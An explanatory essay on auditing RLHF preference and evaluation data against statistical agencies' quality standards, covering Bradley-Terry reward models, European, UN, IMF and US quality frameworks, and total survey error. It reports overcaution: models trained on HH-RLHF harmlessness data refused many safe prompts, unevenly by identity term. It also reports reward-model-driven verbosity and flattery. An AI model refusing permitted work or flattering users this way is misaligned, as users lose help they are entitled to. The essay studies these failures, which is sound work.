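# Auditing human preference and feedback data against the quality standards of statistical agencies

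## What preference data and evaluation datasets are

Preference data record which of two or more language model outputs a person, or a model standing in for a person, judged to be better. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage, and developers use preference data to train it to give answers people like. Preference data are one kind of feedback data, which also include ratings, judgments of whether a reply is harmful, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and written critiques. An evaluation dataset, also called a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with answers or grading rules, which developers use to score models.

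Much of the data in preference and evaluation datasets starts as people's answers to questions, as labour force survey data does. Statistical offices, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the European Union's Eurostat, are public bodies that produce official statistics. They judge survey data against set criteria, including accuracy and timeliness. Whether those criteria suit the data used to train and evaluate language models depends on what the data contains and how developers use it.

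### One preference record

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, represent a preference dataset as a list of records with four parts: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. For example, the prompt could be one that Lambert (2026) uses to illustrate style in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The first response opens with a line of sympathy, then advises practising once and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember. The second bluntly advises the user to practise, sleep and stop worrying. If the annotator, the person who supplies the label, picks the first response, the record contains the prompt, both responses and the label 1.

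The record doesn't show why the annotator chose that response. The annotator may have liked the sympathy, the practical tip, or the longer answer. On many collection forms, annotators give more than a bare choice, commonly a rating on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale in its early work, which doesn't allow ties. Its researchers then collapsed the eight points to a binary label for training, as Lambert notes, so the label no longer distinguished a slight preference from a strong one.

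Nor does the winning response have to be correct. It only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a learned model of human preferences. Lambert takes the standard recipe from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022.

The recipe starts with supervised training, in which developers show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers. The early recipe used around 10,000 of these pairs. Before this step, a model only continues text. Given an opening about the US president in 2006, the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and a plant-breeding treaty. A fully trained model built on it gives the name and the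 dates of the two terms, then stops.

Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. Developers usually build it from the model that came out of supervised training and fit it to preference data; InstructGPT's used 33,000 prompts. The usual link between the scores and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

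P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid converts the difference between them into a probability. If the sympathetic answer scores 2 and the blunt one scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 annotators should choose the sympathetic answer. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. During training, the reward model's loss on each record is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the sympathetic answer and 1.31 if they chose the blunt one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

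The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that annotators' choices are noisy measurements of it. It therefore treats the other 27 annotators' choices as noise, even those of an annotator who consistently prefers blunt answers.

The last step is policy optimisation, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising too hard for its score produces answers that score well but read badly. No annotator looks at the answers during this step. If annotators tended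 to pick longer answers, the reward model has probably learned to score length highly, and optimisation then makes answers longer on every topic. Lambert lists verbosity, flattery and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models this way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by a constant, so it needs the same records as reward modelling and makes the same assumption about them.

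Some newer reward models write out a judgment before they give a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, cites several studies in which such models generalized better than Bradley-Terry ones. NVIDIA still trained its own version by treating recorded preferences as the correct answers, so the change of method did not reduce the dependence on labels.

### Evaluation datasets, answer keys and rubrics

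An evaluation dataset needs a way to decide whether an answer is good. When a question has one right answer, the dataset includes an answer key, and a program can grade the answers. For a multiple-choice test, the key is a letter. The prompt instructs the model to finish with a fixed phrase containing its choice, and the program searches the output for that phrase. This method needs few resources and is repeatable, but it can mark a right answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Lambert warns that scores can drop sharply for that reason alone. For programming tasks, the key is a set of tests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 2,847 training problems from past programming olympiads, where a grader compiles the model's code, runs it and awards 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

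Open-ended tasks need a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Lambert reprints one written for a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts to show in an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten criteria are "hard rules", such as that the answer must contain exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are "principles", such as using engaging language that stimulates curiosity. Whoever applies the rubric can easily count the artefacts, but must still judge whether the language stimulates curiosity.

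The judge is often another language model. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, scored their models by having a judge model compare each answer with a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task themselves. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. These results are somewhat reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons, each percentage could easily be off by ten points.

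The right answers in reward model benchmarks can come from people, programs or other models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tabulates benchmarks by this source. JudgeBench, which covers mathematics, coding and reasoning, uses checkable correctness, while a benchmark of general writing relies on a single human's judgment. RewardBench 2 mixes checkable answers, human labels and model judgments, so its overall score averages over three different standards for a right answer.

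### Who supplies the labels

Large developers buy much of their preference data from vendors who employ contract annotators. In Lambert's account, the buyer and vendor first agree on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and the data then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. Buyers expect to throw out more data from the early batches, when both sides are still working out what the instructions mean.

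Developers also pay for expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour, and names Mercor as one of the platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which is roughly $130 each.

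Users also label data without pay. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses and asks which is better, and the public site Arena lets visitors compare anonymous models side by side. Cai and Li point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody checks their labels, because a platform cannot insert test questions into a private conversation or ask users to label the same pair twice. Some of the clicks do not come from ordinary users. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which draws on 155,577 human-labelled Arena pairs, also uses 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

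Preference labels can also come from language models, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, a model compares two answers against a written principle. The attraction is price. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and one from a model at less than a cent. But model labels often differ from human ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports that a model relabeling its Arena pairs matched the human choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the mismatch must come from careless human choices, though the figure alone cannot show how much. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

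Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labelled and model-made preference data at equal budgets. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, and that a pair both written and labelled by models costs one or two cents. At budgets up to $1,000, the model-made data matched or beat every human source on helpfulness. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 human-labelled pairs, the best human data overtook the best model-made result on helpfulness for two of the three models they trained. On summarisation, the human data never caught up. A model also judged the results, which may have favoured model-made data, although the judge and the labelling model came from different developers.

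### How much still rests on human judgment

No good figure exists for the share of post-training (everything after the initial training on raw text) that depends on human judgment in 2026. Lambert knows of no study of the balance between human and AI feedback across a broad range of tasks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about how they do it.

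RLHF now shares post-training with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program or a rubric scores the answer and nobody compares two responses. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls this a standard stage of post-training. NVIDIA's report on the same model gives perhaps the closest available measure of the split. Late in training, NVIDIA merged several specialised "teacher" models into one. The teacher trained mainly by RLHF handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second, against 60% in the first round for the teachers of reasoning and of agentic tasks such as software engineering. These figures cover only one model, and a share of prompts is weak evidence of the share of human labels behind them.

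Training with checkable rewards still depends on people to write the tasks and settle the answer keys. Surge AI sells datasets of tasks that experts built for this purpose, and in one experiment, training on its software tasks raised Nemotron 3.5 Super from 86.9% to 92.1% on a coding benchmark. In other cases people do much less. For some of Nemotron's financial questions, a model wrote the question from company filings and automated voting checked the answer. Human judgment still seems to steer tone, helpfulness and much of safety fairly directly, while in mathematics and code it now enters a stage earlier, when people write tasks and answer keys. An error in a key does at least as much damage there as a careless preference label does in RLHF.

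### Datasets that recur

Most commercial preference data are private. Research on their quality relies on a handful of public sets:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains pairs of replies that crowdworkers compared for helpfulness or for harm.
- PRISM records how participants in many countries rated models' answers in live conversations, along with a survey of who the participants are.
- PluriHarms collects many people's ratings of how harmful the same prompts are, including prompts on which they disagree.
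- UltraFeedback consists of a language model's ratings of other models' answers, which developers turn into pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one.
- HelpSteer is a series from NVIDIA; *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes HelpSteer2 as 10,000 human-annotated examples and HelpSteer3 as 40,000 pairs scored from −3 to 3.

Developers train working models directly on these datasets. The RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used HelpSteer3, a portion of Arena's user votes and some synthetic safety data. Yet a dataset's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human source produced substantially worse models than another, and that the gap remained after the usual cleaning. Their method, training models on both sources, is expensive and does not identify what is wrong with the data. Published descriptions are not much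 help either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections did not report how often annotators agreed.

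## How statistical offices define and check quality

EU member states that send statistics to Eurostat must also report on their quality, using the criteria in Article 12 of the EU's regulation on European statistics. The United Nations' *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* lists these criteria as relevance, accuracy, timeliness, punctuality, accessibility and clarity, comparability, and coherence. A generation earlier, many statisticians would have treated accuracy as nearly the only criterion.

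### From accuracy to fitness for use

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a group of senior statisticians from across the US government, kept to the older focus on accuracy for decades. In 1978 it published a study of errors in the employment figures from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Its 2001 general guide to survey error named relevance, timeliness and accessibility as parts of quality but dealt only with accuracy. The committee recounts this history in *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020), which makes accuracy part of one of eleven quality dimensions, the headings under which an office judges its data.

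Accuracy alone is not enough to judge data by, because an accurate figure can be useless. A central bank that sets interest rates this month can't use an unemployment rate that arrives in two years, but it may manage well with a rougher one that arrives in three weeks. Statistical offices came to describe good data as "fit for use", an idea that comes from industrial quality management. The United Nations (2019) writes in its *National Quality Assurance Frameworks Manual*, "It is the users' needs that define the quality."

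No single number can measure quality when it is defined by users' needs, because users need several different things. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) first set out a list of dimensions in 2001, Statistics Canada introduced a framework in 2002, and the European Code of Practice followed in 2005. By 2019 the United Nations could report a consensus among statistical agencies that quality has many dimensions and no single measure.

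Improving one dimension of quality can also worsen another. Extra checking makes a figure more accurate but delays its release. A breakdown by town helps local planners but makes respondents easier to identify. In 2018 a panel of the US National Academies urged federal agencies to pay more attention to such trade-offs and less to accuracy alone. However, producers can easily use "fitness for use" to excuse poor data, since almost any poor dataset is fit for some purpose. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology accepts that data of limited accuracy can be valuable when nothing better exists, but only if the producer documents the limitations. Without that documentation, users can't tell whether the data suit their purpose.

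### Institution, process and output

The European Commission adopted the European Statistics Code of Practice on 25 May 2005, and European statisticians revised it in 2011 and 2017. According to *Celebrating 20 years of the European Statistics Code of Practice*, an article on Luxembourg's official statistics site, it now has 16 principles and 84 indicators. Another revision is on the way. At the Code's anniversary event in November 2025, a panel discussed how the Code could take account of artificial intelligence (Eurostat, *European Statistics Code of Practice: anniversary event*, 2025). The Code is self-regulatory. Statistical offices commit to it, and reviewers from other offices periodically check whether they comply.

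The numbering runs only to 15, because the 2017 edition added a principle called 1bis. The principles apply at three levels:

- Institution (principles 1 to 6, with 1bis): professional independence, coordination, a mandate to collect data, adequate resources, commitment to quality, confidentiality, and impartiality.
- Process (principles 7 to 10): sound methodology, appropriate procedures, a reasonable burden on respondents, and cost-effectiveness.
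- Output (principles 11 to 15): relevance, accuracy and reliability, timeliness and punctuality, coherence and comparability, and accessibility and clarity.

Judging whether a statistical office's figures are good involves judging the office itself, because users can check only some qualities of a figure directly. They can see when an office released an unemployment rate of 5.4%, but they can't tell whether it is accurate because nobody knows the true rate. They have to rely on what they know about how the office produced it and whether anyone could have interfered. If a minister can dismiss the chief statistician over an unwelcome figure, users have reason to doubt the next one even if it is correct. The United Nations manual therefore requires that the head of a statistical office alone decide on methods and on the content and timing of releases.

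Evidence about process is a little more direct. For example, before a survey starts, an agency may run cognitive interviews, in which it tries the questions on a few people and finds out how they understood them. This removes one common source of error, though it doesn't prove that the final figure is right.

### The five output principles

Principle 11, relevance, requires that statistics meet users' needs. One of its indicators is that offices regularly monitor user satisfaction and follow up on the results. A statistic can be accurate without being relevant to a particular user. The usual international definition counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for it and have recently looked for it. A survey could measure that group perfectly and still not suit a user who wants to know how many people would like a job, because the definition leaves out those who have given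 up looking.

The example also involves validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept. The frameworks differ in where they place validity. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology considers how well data approximate the intended indicator under objectivity, the part of its framework that contains accuracy. It reserves relevance for whether anyone needs the indicator.

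Principle 12 requires that statistics portray reality accurately and reliably. Accuracy is the closeness of an estimate to the true value. In European statistics, reliability is the closeness of the first published estimate to later, revised ones. If an office publishes a rate of 5.4% and the rate is still 5.4% after all revisions, the first figure was reliable in this sense, even if the true rate was 6.0%. Elsewhere, including in the American committee's usage, reliability usually means that repeated measurement under similar conditions gives consistent results. One indicator under principle 12 is that offices measure and document both sampling errors and other errors.

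Principle 13 covers timeliness and punctuality. Timeliness is the time between the events the data describe and their release. Punctuality is the gap between the planned release date and the actual one. If an office plans to release June's unemployment rate on 28 July and releases it on 30 July, the figure is 30 days old and two days late. An office that always publishes two-year-old data on the promised day is punctual, but its data are not timely. Punctuality matters partly because an unexplained delay can look like political interference. One of the Code's indicators is therefore that offices announce and explain any departure from the release calendar in advance and set a new date.

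Principle 14 covers coherence and comparability. Data are coherent if users can reliably combine them with each other and with related data, such as the survey's unemployment figures with a register of benefit claimants. They are comparable if a gap between the figures for two countries or two years reflects a real difference and not a difference in method. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology treats comparability as part of coherence, and warns against using coherence as a reason never to change a method. When a change is necessary, the office should develop and document a way to connect the old series with the new. One of the Code's indicators for Principle 14 is internal consistency, so the employed and the unemployed should add up to the labour force.

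Principle 15, accessibility and clarity, requires offices to present statistics understandably, release them conveniently, and give everyone access on the same terms, with supporting metadata and guidance. Metadata are information about the data, such as who collected them, when, and with what definitions. Accessibility means that people can obtain the data, and clarity means that they can understand them. A free download with unexplained column names is accessible but unclear. One indicator for this principle is that offices keep users informed about the quality of their output, partly through quality reports. European offices have had common guidelines for these reports since 2003, according to Eurostat's *European Statistical System handbook for quality and metadata reports* (2020).

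The Code covers revisions, meaning published changes to data already released, in four indicators spread across three principles. Under impartiality, indicator 6.3 requires offices to correct errors in published statistics as soon as possible and to publicise the correction, and indicator 6.6 requires advance notice of major revisions and changes of method. Under appropriate procedures, indicator 8.5 requires revisions to follow standard and transparent procedures. Under accuracy and reliability, indicator 12.3 has offices analyse past revisions to improve their sources and methods. Only indicator 12.3 belongs to one of the five output principles, so an auditor who looked only at those principles would miss the other three indicators.

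### How the other frameworks divide quality

The United Nations manual covers much of the same material as the Code because the 2012 version of the UN framework drew on the Code. Its 19 principles are arranged in four levels because it separates managing a country's whole statistical system from managing each institution. It also adds a sixth principle at the output level, for metadata.

IMF staff and national offices use the IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework* (2003) to assess particular economic datasets, such as national accounts and consumer prices. Some of its indicators make sense only for such data, such as one on valuing flows and stocks at market prices. Its five dimensions are integrity, methodological soundness, accuracy and reliability, serviceability, and accessibility. Relevance is listed among the "prerequisites of quality", alongside legal powers and staffing, rather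 than as a dimension. Serviceability combines timeliness, consistency and revision policy, so revision is more prominent than in the European Code. The United Nations handbook warns that an office can't easily build a framework from both the IMF's list and the European or UN one, and in practice has to choose.

The American framework groups its eleven dimensions into three domains. Utility contains relevance, accessibility, timeliness, punctuality and granularity, which is how finely the data break down by time, place or type of person. Objectivity contains coherence as well as accuracy and reliability, which count as one dimension. Integrity contains scientific integrity, credibility, computer and physical security, and confidentiality. The committee meant the framework for all data, including administrative records, sensor readings and files that agencies create with machine learning, while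 the European Code was written for official statistics. The committee defines credibility as users' confidence in data, based on the producer's qualifications and past performance. This dimension fits awkwardly with the rest because a respected producer could score well on it with a bad dataset.

| | European Code | UN manual | IMF framework | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Output principle | Output principle | Prerequisite | Dimension |
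| Accuracy and reliability | Output principle | Output principle | Dimension | Dimension |
| Timeliness | Shares a principle with punctuality | Shares a principle with punctuality | Part of serviceability | Dimension |
| Punctuality | Shares a principle with timeliness | Shares a principle with timeliness | Part of accessibility | Dimension |
| Coherence and comparability | Output principle | Output principle | Part of serviceability | Dimension, called coherence |
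| Accessibility | Output principle, with clarity | Output principle, with clarity | Dimension | Dimension |
| Metadata | Part of accessibility and clarity | Output principle | Part of accessibility | Part of accessibility |
| Revision | Four indicators | Three requirements | Part of serviceability, and of accuracy and reliability | No separate dimension |
| Granularity | No separate principle | No separate principle | No separate dimension | Dimension |
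| Confidentiality | Institutional principle | Institutional principle | Prerequisite | Dimension |

The four lists differ more in arrangement than in content. All include relevance, accuracy, timeliness, consistency with other data and access to documentation. But Arora (2026), the director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, wrote that to his knowledge the world's statisticians had not yet agreed on a common definition of data quality, though those in the United States seemed to be converging on the committee's framework. Two audits of the same data could therefore use the same word, most obviously "reliability", to report different things.

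### Total survey error

Accuracy is defined as closeness to the true value. To explain how an estimate comes to be wrong, survey statisticians use total survey error, the sum of everything that separates a survey estimate from that value. Its two branches are errors of representation, which arise when the people who answer differ from the population they stand for, and errors of measurement, which arise when the recorded answers differ from the values the questions were meant to capture.

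An unemployment survey with invented figures shows how the branches combine. Suppose the true unemployment rate is 6.0%, and the office draws its sample from a list of home addresses. Three errors of representation can follow:

- Coverage error: the list leaves out people who live in hostels or sleep on friends' sofas, and they are unemployed more often than others. Among the people the list does cover, the rate is 5.8%.
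- Nonresponse error: 75% of the employed people in the sample answer, but only 70% of the unemployed. The expected rate among those who answer falls to 5.4%.
- Sampling error: the office interviews some people and not others. With 10,000 respondents in the labour force, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction.

Measurement adds further errors. Under the usual definition, someone who did a few hours of paid work last week is employed. But if asked whether they have a job, that person may well say no and add that they are looking for one. If the office wrongly records 0.6% of its employed respondents as unemployed for this reason, the expected unemployment estimate rises from 5.4% to 6.0%.

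The survey's estimate is right only because its errors happen to cancel. If the office reworded the question so that nobody misunderstood it, and changed nothing else, the estimate would get worse. An accurate total therefore doesn't show that the survey is sound. The errors probably won't cancel in the same way for young people, for one region, or next year.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists several sources of measurement error: the wording of the question, the method of collection (people may answer differently on a phone screen than face to face), the interviewer, and the respondent, who may forget, hide something sensitive or give the answer that sounds best. Processing can also introduce errors after the interview, for instance when a clerk enters the wrong code.

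Errors from any of these sources can be systematic, pushing the estimate in one direction, or random, scattering it around its average. Statisticians call the systematic part bias and measure the random part by its variance. They commonly combine the two as mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the survey with the corrected question, the expected estimate is about 0.57 points too low and the standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 0.23 points. The square root of the mean squared error is therefore 0.61 points. Quadrupling the sample to 40,000 halves the standard error but reduces the root mean squared error only to 0.58 points. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from who is on the address list and who agrees to answer, and a larger sample drawn in the same way affects neither.

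A real office doesn't know the true rate, so it can't do this calculation as neatly. Robert Groves and Lars Lyberg write in *Total survey error* (2010) that estimating the components of error places heavy demands on a survey's design, and that most surveys don't do it. They also note that the framework leaves out the non-statistical dimensions of quality. For example, an estimate of total survey error wouldn't show that a figure came out too late to be useful.

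Offices therefore rely on partial checks. They can compare their estimates with a more trusted source, if there is one, or rerun an analysis under different assumptions to see how much the result changes. They also publish indicators that are easier to compute, such as the response rate. The United Nations manual gives the response rate as a proxy for accuracy, but it is a weak one. In the invented survey, about 75% of people respond and nonresponse lowers the estimate by 0.4 points. If only 40% responded, but the employed and the unemployed were equally likely to respond, nonresponse would cause no bias despite the much lower response rate.

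## Relevance: whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure

A statistical office defines unemployment before it counts the unemployed, but annotators who pick the "more helpful" of two answers often have no definition of "helpful" to apply.

For several well-known datasets, researchers deliberately left the quality being rated undefined. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, because the researchers wanted to test a training technique rather than prescribe values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. They rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the score from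 1 to 100 that the software recorded. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) fixed only the two ends of its scale, with a question about Seattle's weather at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. Each of 100 annotators placed the same 150 prompts on the scale according to their own values.

Leaving harm without a strict definition is a reasonable choice for PRISM and PluriHarms, which were designed to study how people's views differ, because a strict definition would have removed much of that variation. The choice is harder to defend when a developer pools the labels to train one model, because nobody can then say what the pooled label means.

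### Relevance and validity

Labels are valid if they capture the intended concept, and relevant if someone needs that concept. Valid labels can still be the wrong data for a particular use. For the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke bad behaviour, which is known as red-teaming, and to choose the *more harmful* of two replies at each turn. The conversation then continued from that reply. This suited researchers studying how badly a model could behave, but was much less useful to developers of harmless assistants, who need to teach a model what to do. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this when they advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

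Many later users had still other purposes. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a general test bed for preference training or cited the work as background. The European Code requires statistical offices to monitor their users, and such monitoring would have revealed this.

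Even a perfect measure of preference may not be what a developer needs. Kirk and colleagues point out that people can prefer things that are bad for them, such as models that pretend to be human. Developers who want to know what is good for users also need other evidence.

### What annotators take "helpful" and "good" to mean

In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will pick the sympathetic answer. One who reads it as "quick to act on" may pick the blunt one. The two annotators might agree about what the user needs and disagree only about what "helpful" means.

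Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the problem, because each annotator would give the same answer next week. If annotators' values really conflict, a developer might train a model to adapt to each user, but if they only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

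HH-RLHF offers some evidence of differing readings of "helpful" and "harmless". In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model trained partly on this dataset still scored the rejected reply above the chosen one in 26% of pairs. They also had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. The two models may share a reading of "helpful" and "harmless" that the annotators didn't, but careless clicks by the annotators would produce much the same pattern.

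An overall score also doesn't show which qualities the annotator weighed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied this with the models of that time. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. A regression estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in restating what the user had supplied, lowered it much less.

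A second experiment suggests that annotators often missed factual errors, though they may also have cared little about them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then checked a subset of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), but this doesn't show whether a confident tone raised the scores or better answers simply sounded more confident. Still, a developer who pays for "quality" labels to get accurate answers is probably buying, in part, a measure of tone. The models in the study are long out of date, but the problem may persist because checking facts still takes more effort than noticing tone.

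### What counted as harmless

Chehbouni and colleagues audited HH-RLHF to see what workers had done without a definition of harm. Most had tried to provoke something racist, violent or illegal. Others had asked harmless questions, such as what the model would write with alphabet soup. The auditors then took a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations in which a reply counted as the more harmless one, and sorted these 4,200 by hand:

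- 11.8% were acceptable: the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful: the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful: the model complied with the request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities.

The auditors did the sorting themselves and looked at each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgment. But even large sorting errors would leave acceptable replies in the minority.

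Such results can arise even when workers choose carefully. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and one reply gives detailed instructions while the other gives vague ones. The worker correctly marks the detailed reply as more harmful, and the vague one enters the dataset as the preferred "harmless" reply. Even a meaningless string of punctuation would have been preferred to the detailed reply. The collection method made pairs of harmful replies more likely because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so from the second turn on the model was often continuing a conversation that already contained harmful content.

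A comparison records which reply was preferred but not how good either one was, so a choice between two terrible replies leaves the same record as a choice between two excellent ones. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this loss matters even with unlimited, error-free rankings. For example, one way of answering might be slightly worse than another on most prompts and vastly better on a few. It could be the best choice overall, but the rankings would show only that it usually lost. In their formal model, training chooses among abilities that a language model already has. For any such model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some goal on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of abilities.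 This is a worst case, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much a particular dataset loses.

Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from HH-RLHF by training three small, older models, none with extensive prior safety training, on either the helpfulness data alone or the full dataset. They then counted refusals on a test that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous.

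| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% |

Models trained on the harmlessness data learned to refuse, but not selectively. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted some replies that weren't refusals, because the models often apologised for not understanding the question. Part of the apparent gain in safety is therefore probably a loss of competence, as one would expect when 44.5% of the preferred replies in the data were failures.

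Refusals of safe prompts also varied by the group the prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness data, so the models may have learned to associate some identity terms with harmful prompts. In support of this, removing every record whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms cut GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts from 33.7% to 23.2%. OPT's rate also fell, to 21.4%, but Pythia's rose slightly.

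The size of these effects wouldn't carry over to a current model, but Anthropic had seen the same tendency in its own models. Bai and colleagues report that many early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this to how easy "I can't answer that" is to learn and how well it scores on harmlessness. Because workers had picked the worse reply each time, the data showed what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful response to a harmful request looks like.

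### Whether there was a preference to record

Everything so far assumes that annotators had some judgment to report. Survey researchers have doubted this about their own respondents since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens in RLHF, and divide annotators' responses into four types:

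- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it. It contains no information about values, so developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information, but a change of wording or context can change the answer. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
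- A measurement artifact reflects a failure of the process, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale or not reading the reply. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference is a real attitude, though not always a settled one. Developers can train on it, and where people differ, they should represent the difference.

Asking the same person the same question twice would test whether their ratings are consistent, but preference datasets rarely include repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues instead searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person typed "Hello", received an offer of help, and rated this same exchange 10,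 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Of the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences include one person's ratings of 87 and 54 for the same noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind.

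### How well the figures hold up

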